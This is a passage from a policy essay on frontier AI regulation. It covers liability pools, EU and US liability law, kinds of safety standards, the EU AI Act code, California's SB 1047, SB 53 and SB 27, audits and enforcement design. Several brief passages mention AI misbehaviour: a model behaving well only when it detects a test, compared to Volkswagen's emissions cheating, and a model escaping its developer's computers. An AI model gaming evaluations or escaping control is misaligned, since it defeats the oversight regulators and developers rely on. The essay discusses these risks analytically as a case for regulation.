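The shared pool is more promising than the limit, and a law could include either without the other. An essay in Lawfare proposes "shared residual liability", under which frontier companies would together cover damages that one of them couldn't pay. If six developers each had to contribute up to $10 billion, an accident at one could cost the other five up to $50 billion in total, so each would have good reason to worry about the most careless member. Nuclear operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although Joseph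 Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), attributed this mainly to their fear that another accident would end the industry. But the pool would also reduce each developer's share of the cost of its own accidents, and its members might try to keep small competitors out.

### The law in December 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims prove that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive remains in place and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

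The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to hand over evidence. It can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is likely to be true. These rules would help the hospital patient's family. But only individuals can claim, not businesses, and the directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive also still requires a defect, so it doesn't make companies liable for every harm their software causes.

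Congress has no comparable law, but members have proposed several.

| Proposal | When the developer would pay |
|---|---|
| **AI LEAD Act**, Senate bill, September 2025 | A defective design, a missing warning or a broken warranty causes harm |
| **Trump America AI Act**, Senate draft, March 2026 | It breaches a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm |
| **Hawley–Murphy bill**, Senate, autumn 2026 | It fails to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking abilities |
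| **CLAIM Act**, House draft, October 2026 | Its AI causes harm, even if it took reasonable care |

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would make familiar product liability rules federal law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a business using the AI could ask a court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. According to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a victim wouldn't always have to point to a safer design. Lawyers at Drug and Device Law (2025) objected that the bill's findings seem to rest on chatbot lawsuits in which no court had yet found anyone liable. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act as another move towards product liability.

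The CLAIM Act would go furthest. Representative Lori Trahan released it to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed a narrower bill that would add criminal as well as civil liability for hacking by AI agents, and would also cover the businesses that operate the agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

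Federal preemption of state law could matter as much as any of these bills. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would create a duty of care and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That might prevent a state from adopting the ARCH Act. A House draft from June, by contrast, would have kept product liability claims and other common-law remedies, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing liability legislation, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026), but Trump could veto it.

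States have moved both toward and away from holding developers liable. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the model. By contrast, Illinois considered a liability shield for developers, and California's SB 53 lost its liability provisions after industry lobbying, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

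The leading lawsuits concern chatbots and vulnerable users. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In an important early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claim go ahead. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for negligence and defective design.

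A case from December 2025 is closer to the problem of harm to strangers, because the victim wasn't the user. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Because her son did the killing, the case raises the same question of intervening violence as the hospital attack.

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. This is the largest payment so far, though it was unrelated to safety. The law set damages for each book, so the authors didn't have to prove how much each copy had cost them. Lawmakers who want liability to influence developers could also set a fixed sum for each violation, which would avoid many of the arguments that would delay the hospital case.

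### Whether liability makes products safer or scarcer

Medicine provides the most evidence, and it is mixed. American soldiers can't sue over treatment in military hospitals. *Defensive Medicine* (Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, 2019) found that hospitals spent about 5% less on patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits had mainly produced unnecessary care. But *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, 2022) found that hospital safety gradually got worse in five states after they capped some malpractice damages.

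Malpractice law may be a weak deterrent because so few victims use it. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991) found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care in New York hospitals filed a claim. People harmed by an AI model could be just as unlikely to sue, since many won't know that a model was involved.

Vaccines are the standard example of liability driving out a useful product. In the early 1980s parents sued the makers of the whooping cough vaccine, claiming that it had caused brain damage. Manufacturers left the market, and the price of a dose rose from less than a dollar to more than $11 by 1986. That year Congress created a fund, financed by a tax on vaccines, that compensates injured children without proof of fault. Vaccines were a small, not very profitable business for large drug companies, so leaving was easy. A frontier developer is much less likely to abandon its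 main product, although it might withhold a model from hospitals or charge them more.

Makers of small aircraft also blamed lawsuits when American production fell from almost 18,000 planes in 1978 to fewer than 1,000 in 1994. A recession and a glut of used planes also contributed. In 1994 Congress ended most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* that the chance of an accident then fell by about 14% for the affected planes. Owners who could no longer sue the manufacturer flew less at night, filed more flight plans and retired old aircraft.

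This is a reason not to put all the liability for AI harm on developers. A hospital that deploys an AI agent can limit what the agent has access to, just as a pilot can decide not to fly at night, and the hospital will be less careful if someone else always pays. The argument doesn't apply to a stranger who dies in a biological attack, because that person could have done nothing to prevent it.

Liability can also affect companies further along the supply chain. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied medical implants in the 1990s, when lawsuits over a failed jaw implant reached the chemical companies that had supplied its materials. Some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, which needed the plastic but bought only a few kilograms of it. Patenting of new implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' own innovation hardly changed.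 A frontier developer that faced liability for everything its customers built might similarly refuse to serve medical start-ups that brought it little revenue.

The amount of liability also seems to matter. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that American manufacturers spent more on research as their liability costs rose from a low level, apparently because safer designs saved them money. Liability discouraged research only at very high levels.

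## Safety standards set by government

The government sets a safety standard before an accident happens, so officials have to define what a safe model is, or what a careful developer does. Under liability, a developer chooses its own precautions, and a court may decide years later that they were inadequate.

### Four rules for one risk

Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. It could write any of these rules.

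| Kind of standard | Sample rule | How a developer could obey it and leave people in danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive** | Run a filter that blocks questions about any germ on the state's list | Answer questions about a germ the list omits |
| **Performance** | Do not release a model that raises novices' success at growing a harmless stand-in germ by more than 10 percentage points | Release a model that passes the trial but helps with a step the trial left out |
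| **Management-based** | Work out how the model could help an attacker, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan and keep records | Write a weak plan and follow it |
| **Approval before release** | Do not release a model until a state agency has examined the evidence and approved it | Convince an agency that lacks the expertise to object |

A prescriptive standard specifies the most and a management-based rule the least. Approval before release doesn't fit neatly into that order, because it determines who decides and when. An agency could base its approval on the filter, the trial or the plan, but its decisions would be arbitrary without some criteria.

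The filter rule is the easiest to enforce, since an inspector only has to check that the filter is running. The rule makes sense if officials know which safeguard works and expect it to keep working. But users may learn to reword their questions until the filter misses them, and a developer that invented a better safeguard would still have to run the old one.

The trial rule leaves the choice of safeguard to the developer, but the result is hard to measure. Suppose 100 novices attempt the laboratory work with a search engine and 10 succeed, while another 100 attempt it with the model and 20 succeed. The measured increase is 10 percentage points, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be from zero to 20. Groups of 400 would narrow the range to between 5 and 15 points, but the trial would cost four times as much, and the developer might have a newer model ready before it ended.

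Companies can also design a product to pass the test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model could similarly behave well only when it detects signs of a test, even if nobody programmed it to do so.

Under the planning rule, the people who know the model best write the plan. But, as with California's SB 53, a company can comply by making a vague promise and keeping it. Giving an official the power to reject poor plans would partly fix this.

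Requiring approval shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Under the other rules, a developer may release a model unless officials can show that it broke the rule, whereas an agency with the power of approval can block the release until the evidence convinces it. The US Food and Drug Administration has this power over drugs. In the early 1960s its reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, mostly in other countries. The disadvantage is that officials have a reason to be slow, because the public blames them for approving a dangerous product but rarely for delaying a useful one. An approval rule that applies only at release also does not cover a model that its developer uses internally for months.

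### How long a technical standard takes

Statutes tend to use words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and technical standards turn them into requirements an engineer can check. For example, a law might require ladders to be strong enough for normal use, and the standard would specify how much weight a rung must hold and how to test it.

The European Commission starts the process by asking the regional standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. National standards institutes send experts to a committee, which agrees on a draft. The institutes collect public comments and vote, the committee revises the text, and the institutes usually vote again. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Once it is listed, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers.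 The whole process commonly takes about three years.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, relied on such standards for its rules on "high-risk" systems, like software that sorts job applications, but the timetable slipped badly.

- **May 2023.** The Commission requested the standards, with a deadline of April 2025.
- **August 2024.** The AI Act entered into force. Its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026.
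- **October 2025.** With the deadline six months past, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that allowed them to skip the second vote. The first draft standard went out for public comment.
- **November 2025.** The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready.
- **2026.** The EU adopted the delay. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business newspaper Yicai.

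Companies will therefore start following the rules at least four and a half years after the Commission asked for the standards. This is partly because the committee began work before the Act was final and had little established practice to write down, whereas people who write a standard for ladders can draw on decades of experience with how ladders fail.

### Europe's rules for frontier models

The EU regulated frontier models without waiting for technical standards. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

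The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duty to mitigate goes beyond anything in SB 53.

The Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that provides one answer. Independent experts wrote it with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. This took about nine months, far less time than the technical standards.

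The code's safety chapter is a management-based rule. Every signatory has to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For biological weapons, a developer states in advance which levels of capability would worry it and how much risk it would accept. It then tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff, and adds safeguards. It may go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable by its own criteria, and it has to send a report explaining the decision to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The developer sets its own limit, as in California, but has to justify it to officials, who can reject the justification.

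Signing the code is optional. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that it does.

These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also demand documents and order a company to fix a problem. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, so a 10% chance of that fine would justify spending up to €60 million to avoid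 it. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million couldn't justify spending that much even if the fine were certain.

The office has few people to use these powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed officials now expected providers to have their documentation ready. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents such companies and had found the office very cooperative until then.

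Requesting information is a mild but sensible first step for a small office, because a misleading answer can itself lead to a fine. The office has also opened channels for whistleblowers, the public and businesses that build on the models. It may need these other sources of information. Brando Benifei, a politician who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to one report.

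### Why SB 1047 failed

California came close to adopting binding standards in 2024. SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, combined three kinds of standard. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, which is a management-based standard, and to be able to shut a model down completely, which is a prescriptive one. It also contained a very loose performance standard, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

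The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. If a violation caused harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, a first violation could have cost the developer up to $50 million on top of any damages. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After lawmakers amended it, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

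In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He said that selecting by size and cost could miss small, specialised models that were just as dangerous and give the public "a false sense of security". He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI could do, and said that any framework had to keep pace with the technology. The California State Assembly quoted the passage on trajectory analysis in its analysis of SB 53.

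Newsom's objection about size became much weaker a year later, when he signed SB 53 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Where a model is deployed also matters little if it gives a stranger instructions for a weapon or escapes from its developer's computers. His complaint about evidence was stronger, because in 2024 nobody had a reliable way to say which risks were unreasonable, and developers would have had to guess what a court would decide. He was also concerned about keeping pace with the technology. An earlier version of the bill would have let a new Frontier Model Division update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

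### SB 27 and the pace of research

California lawmakers again proposed binding rules on 7 December 2026, in a package of bills aimed mainly at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. The package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

SB 27, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the most prescriptive of the detailed proposals because it would regulate how developers use their computers from day to day. Some bills are stricter, but they would limit what companies may build. Another state bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *RTFB*, and the federal bill that Barrett covered would ban superintelligence permanently.

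*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would begin on 1 April 2027. The limits would apply to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Becker expects this to cover five companies (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

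One limit caps the share of a developer's computing power that may go to frontier research, including training. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now. If it were 40%, a developer with 100 units of computing power that used 60 for research would have to cut back to 40. If it grew to 150 units the next year, it could use 60 again. The cap would slow a growing company's research without stopping it. It would also give the company a reason to serve more customers, because the computers that serve them count towards the total.

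The other limit is a delay before a developer may use a new model to automate its own research. The bill doesn't yet specify the length of this delay either. If it were three months, a developer that finished a model on 1 May could sell it immediately but couldn't use it to automate research until 1 August. The effect would depend on how fast models were improving. If their usefulness for research doubled every three months, the developer would be working with models half as useful as its newest. If it doubled once a year, they would be only about 16% less useful. The delay would therefore have the most effect during the runaway improvement that the bill's supporters fear, and rather little otherwise.

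California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027 it could also restrict the rate of progress in other ways or require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. Developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among safety, research and customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

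Like the germ filter rule, SB 27 encourages developers to switch to something equivalent that the law doesn't mention. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it but list several ways around it. They worry most that models below 10²⁵ operations are exempt from both limits. Training methods improve so fast that a new model under the threshold may already beat a larger one from several months earlier, so a developer could automate its research with small models and lose little time. It could also count operations in whichever way made its research look smallest, or let a start-up do the research and then buy the results.

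Enforcement would start slowly too. Independent checks of the monthly reports wouldn't begin until October 2028, 18 months after the limits take effect, and the regulator would have no power to audit developers until then. The fine would be up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill also leaves that percentage blank. At $1 million a day, ignoring a three-month delay would cost about $90 million. A company that had spent more than $1 billion on research might think that worth paying to stay ahead.

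The best argument for SB 27 is that it would restrain competitors at the same time, at least those that California can regulate. At the bill's launch, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that companies mostly don't follow even basic safety practices because they aren't willing to risk falling behind (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

Whether the bill is worth its risks depends largely on how soon self-improvement might take off. Mowshowitz endorsed the bill because takeoff might be less than a year away, but would have rejected a similar one a year earlier for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. That fear is still reasonable, since no government has experience setting such limits. If takeoff is ten years away, a badly chosen cap could hold back useful research for little gain.

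### Who decides what is safe enough

In September 2026, ARI and 19 other organisations, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set enforceable safety standards. They argued that companies had repeatedly released products that endangered users, and that neither lawmakers nor the public could tell whether developers kept their own safety commitments. They didn't specify what the standards should be.

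ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that each developer write its own safety framework and that a federal regulator set minimum standards for it in five areas: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models acting outside human control. The regulator would draw on industry practice, government tests and independent research. For biological weapons, for example, the developer would say what test result would make it add safeguards or halt a release, and the regulator could reject a threshold that was too lax.

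A company that complied could still be sued. This fits Shavell's finding that liability gives the most dangerous firms a reason to do more than the minimum.

ARI also says that the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria, although the president's June order gave it no authority to do so. If ARI is right, developers need something like government approval before release but don't know the criteria for getting it, so published standards would make regulation more predictable for them.

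Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that fixed rules suit AI badly. Regulators usually write rules for a fairly stable group of products with well-understood problems, whereas AI tools do very different jobs, fail in different ways and keep changing. If a rule banned the use of racial data, for example, a model could still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban could stop its developer from noticing. Coglianese and Crum would instead require companies to look for risks, write plans, test their systems, keep records and have people monitor the systems continually.

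Coglianese and Crum's argument is stronger against a single set of rules for everything from film recommendations to self-driving cars than against rules for a handful of companies and a few catastrophic harms. They accept prescriptive rules for well-specified risks, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis hotline to someone who asks how to harm themselves. Requests for help with a known biological weapon seem about as easy to specify. Coglianese and Crum are more doubtful about performance tests for general-purpose models, because such models have so many uses.

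ARI's blueprint is closer to Coglianese and Crum's position than the word "binding" suggests, since it is a management-based system with minimum standards added. For their part, they suggest that some risky systems may need a regulator to approve the company's plan. The two sides still disagree about whether officials can know enough to define an adequate plan for every developer. ARI thinks officials can if they test models themselves, while Coglianese and Crum doubt that outsiders could define or monitor all the outputs that matter.

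### What management-based rules have achieved

The best-known evidence comes from factories. In the 1990s, fourteen American states required or encouraged manufacturers that used toxic chemicals to study their processes and write plans for reducing pollution. Many didn't require companies to carry out their plans. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear, 2007) followed about 31,000 plants across the country, some covered by these laws and some not. The covered plants cut their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, and they were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The effect lasted about six years.

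That result is impressive for a rule that set no limit on pollution, but it relies on the companies' own estimates in the Toxics Release Inventory, and a planning law may have changed how they made those estimates. States that passed such laws may also have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways.

A factory may also have a financial motive to cut pollution. It has usually paid for the solvent it releases into the air, so a plan to release less may reveal a way to save money. An AI developer is unlikely to find savings by studying how its model could help a terrorist.

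Food safety rules offer a second test. Since the early 2000s, American juice makers have had to identify where contamination could enter their process and control it at those points. *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) found that illnesses linked to juice then fell. But the juice rule is only partly management-based, because it also requires each company to use a treatment of its choice that kills all but one in 100,000 of the relevant germs. Juice makers also find out within weeks if a bad batch makes people ill, while an AI developer with a poor plan for preventing biological attacks might see no sign of trouble until an attack happened.

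### Obsolescence, box-ticking and capture

Any rule for frontier AI may be out of date by the time it applies, as SB 27's exemption for smaller models may be. ARI proposes that the regulator revise its standards and thresholds on a fixed schedule, and that the whole law expire after nine years unless Congress renews it. If a danger arose between revisions, senior officials could halt a developer's work immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

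This works well for thresholds, which a regulator can change quickly, but less well for tests, which take time to develop, as the European delays suggest. ARI also wants each revision to protect the public at least as well as the one before, so that companies can't lobby for weaker rules. This requirement is hard to apply when the test itself changes. If the old standard allowed a model to answer 5% of dangerous questions on one test, and the new standard allows 10% on a harder test, a regulator would have to run both tests on the same models to know which standard is stricter.

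A company can also comply only on paper. After BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, members of Congress read the company's plan for dealing with an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which federal officials had approved. It included measures to protect walruses, which don't live there, as did the plans of three other oil companies.

Examiners can prevent some paper compliance by testing safeguards instead of reading about them. An examiner who finds a walrus in a spill plan can infer that nobody thought about the Gulf, but a staged spill would also show whether the equipment worked. Similarly, government experts could test a frontier developer's safeguards by trying to get weapons advice out of its model. Requiring a specific result, as the juice rule does, also makes paper compliance harder.

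The last objection is that large companies will use the rules to their advantage. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million, so the rules could protect the large company from its small competitor. The usual remedy is a threshold that exempts smaller developers. ARI's blueprint applies only to developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in a year. Mowshowitz argues that SB 27 would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because its main restrictions apply only to frontier developers. Thresholds answer the objection well for small companies that stay small, but a company about to cross one would still face the whole cost at once.

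Thresholds don't prevent the other kind of capture, in which the people who write the rules come to share the industry's view of them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee writing the AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. That doesn't prove they weakened the standards, since companies employ most of the people who understand the subject. ARI would let developers contribute to the standards but leave the final text to the regulator. It would also restrict examiners from moving to the companies they examine, and suggests hiring them under the special pay rules of a national laboratory. The restriction has to come with higher pay, because few experts would give up the chance of a job at a frontier developer for an ordinary government salary.

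## Independent audits and mixed designs

An independent audit can give a disclosure rule some of the force of a safety standard, because the auditor can catch a developer breaking its published promises. But the auditor checks the developer only against the audit's criteria, so those criteria matter at least as much as the auditor's skill.

### What the auditor compares the company with

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against standards that the company didn't write. Frontier AI has no such standards, so lawmakers who require an audit have to choose a benchmark. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with dangerous pathogens. Its framework promises a filter on these requests, but an expert can get past the filter in about two hours.

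An auditor checking the developer's public statements would repeat the test, find the same 99% and approve. An auditor checking compliance with the developer's framework would confirm that the filter was running and also approve. One applying the industry's best practice would object if rivals' filters held out for seven hours. One applying a government minimum of 20 hours would fail both the developer and those rivals. Only the last audit enforces a level of safety that someone outside the industry chose. Illinois's annual audit mostly checks compliance with the developer's framework.

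A case involving breast implants in Europe shows an audit with the wrong benchmark. Medical device makers there choose a private body to certify them, and the French implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, to assess the company's quality system. It never inspected the business records or the implants. In 2010 French officials discovered that the company had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone.

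### How an audit of a frontier developer would work

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would audit the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. An auditor who tests only the released product would miss a stolen model or managers overruling the safety team.

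The auditor would therefore need access to the model's internals, the staff, and records of training, decisions and the allocation of computing power. Developers understandably worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise material that no outsider may see.

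Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence readers can place in them. At level 1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and covers the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading companies. A leading company could therefore pass the recommended audit despite having deceived its auditor.

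An auditor would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire when they stopped holding, for instance because the developer had changed the model. Yearly reports are too infrequent to reflect such changes. If a developer updates its models every two months, most of what the auditor examined in January will have been replaced by summer.

To keep auditors independent, the design requires them to disclose financial ties, uses standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and makes people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for accountants in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million in 2000 for the audit and $27 million for other work, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting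 its client.

Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for audits. They are frank about what audits can't yet do, which makes the paper more than promotion. On who should pay, though, they mostly call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay.

### Who hires the auditor

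The best evidence on auditor payment comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could pollute heavily had to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

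The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of the job rather than from using different auditors.

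The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. This evidence is stronger than what exists for most instruments, because the new auditors were assigned to plants at random.

Since the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. In principle, either central assignment or repeated checks might be enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI auditor expects $5 million of profit from a client and has a 60% chance of losing the client if it reports a serious fault. Honesty then costs it $3 million on average. If a government check has a 5% chance of exposing a false report, and exposure would cost the auditor a licence worth $20 million, lying costs only $1 million on average, so the auditor keeps quiet. Central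 assignment would remove the $3 million cost of honesty. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% would instead increase the average cost of lying to $4 million, making honesty less expensive than lying even if the developer still picks the auditor.

Under the White House accord, companies are hiring auditors of their own choosing, and nobody repeats the auditors' work to check it. The auditors won't necessarily soften their findings, since a large audit firm may care more about its reputation than about one client. But Arthur Andersen presumably cared about its reputation too, and it still approved Enron's misleading accounts.

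The lesson from Gujarat also applies imperfectly to AI. A second engineer can repeat a pollution measurement at the same chimney, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a safety plan is adequate. Repeated checks therefore suit test results better than overall verdicts. Assigning auditors at random also helps less in a market with five developers and three qualified auditors, because they would all soon know each other. Paying auditors from a central fund, which the developers could finance, would still remove the financial tie between an auditor and the developer it audits.

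Catching violations isn't enough if officials do little about them. In a second experiment in Gujarat, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers doubled the rate of official inspections at randomly chosen plants, but compliance improved only slightly. The regulator reserved heavy penalties for extreme polluters, and officials were already better at finding those plants by choosing where to inspect than by visiting plants at random.

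### Escalating enforcement

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite set out a widely used pyramid of responses to violations. Officials start at the bottom with persuasion, which should resolve most cases. If persuasion fails, they send a warning, then impose a fine, then prosecute, then suspend the company's licence and finally revoke it. They move back down the pyramid when the company starts to cooperate.

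Officials begin gently because many companies are willing to comply, and treating them as criminals makes them less so. But persuasion works partly because officials can escalate to sanctions. A regulator also needs the moderate penalties in the middle of the pyramid. Suppose a developer would save $60 million by skipping a required test, and the regulator's only sanction is to ban a product worth $50 billion. A ban over one missed test is unlikely. If the developer puts the chance at 0.1%, its expected loss is $50 million, so it skips the test. If officials could also fine it $1 million a day, and had an 80% chance of doing so for 90 days, the expected loss would rise by $72 million and the developer would run the test.

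Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the government approves them, and breaking them becomes an offence. California's SB 53 includes the first and last steps but not government approval. Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public interest group the same information and power to act as the regulator, to stop officials growing too friendly with the companies.

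The enforcement pyramid assumes that the regulator and the company will deal with each other repeatedly. A catastrophe might happen while officials are still drafting a warning, so a version for frontier AI needs to let regulators go straight to the strongest sanctions. A government could also abuse its discretion over enforcement by fining developers it dislikes and only trying to persuade the ones it favors.

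### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes giving much of the regulator's work to private firms. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators that can show how they would achieve them. Every AI company within the scheme would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write and enforce detailed rules for its clients. The government would revoke a regulator's licence if its clients failed to meet the required outcomes.

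Private regulators could pay for scarce experts and would compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the targets. The government would need to know what result it wanted, but not which filter or test would produce it. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as the California committee's staff feared under SB 813. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by monitoring results.

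A government can judge private regulators by their results when accidents are frequent. If self-driving cars overseen by one regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, officials will soon notice. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison. Suppose a good regulator keeps its clients' yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a bad one lets it reach 1%. Over ten years, the good regulator has a 99% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and the bad one still has a 90% chance. The government would have to judge them on something else, such as how long safeguards withstand an attack, and it would need its own experts to choose that measure.

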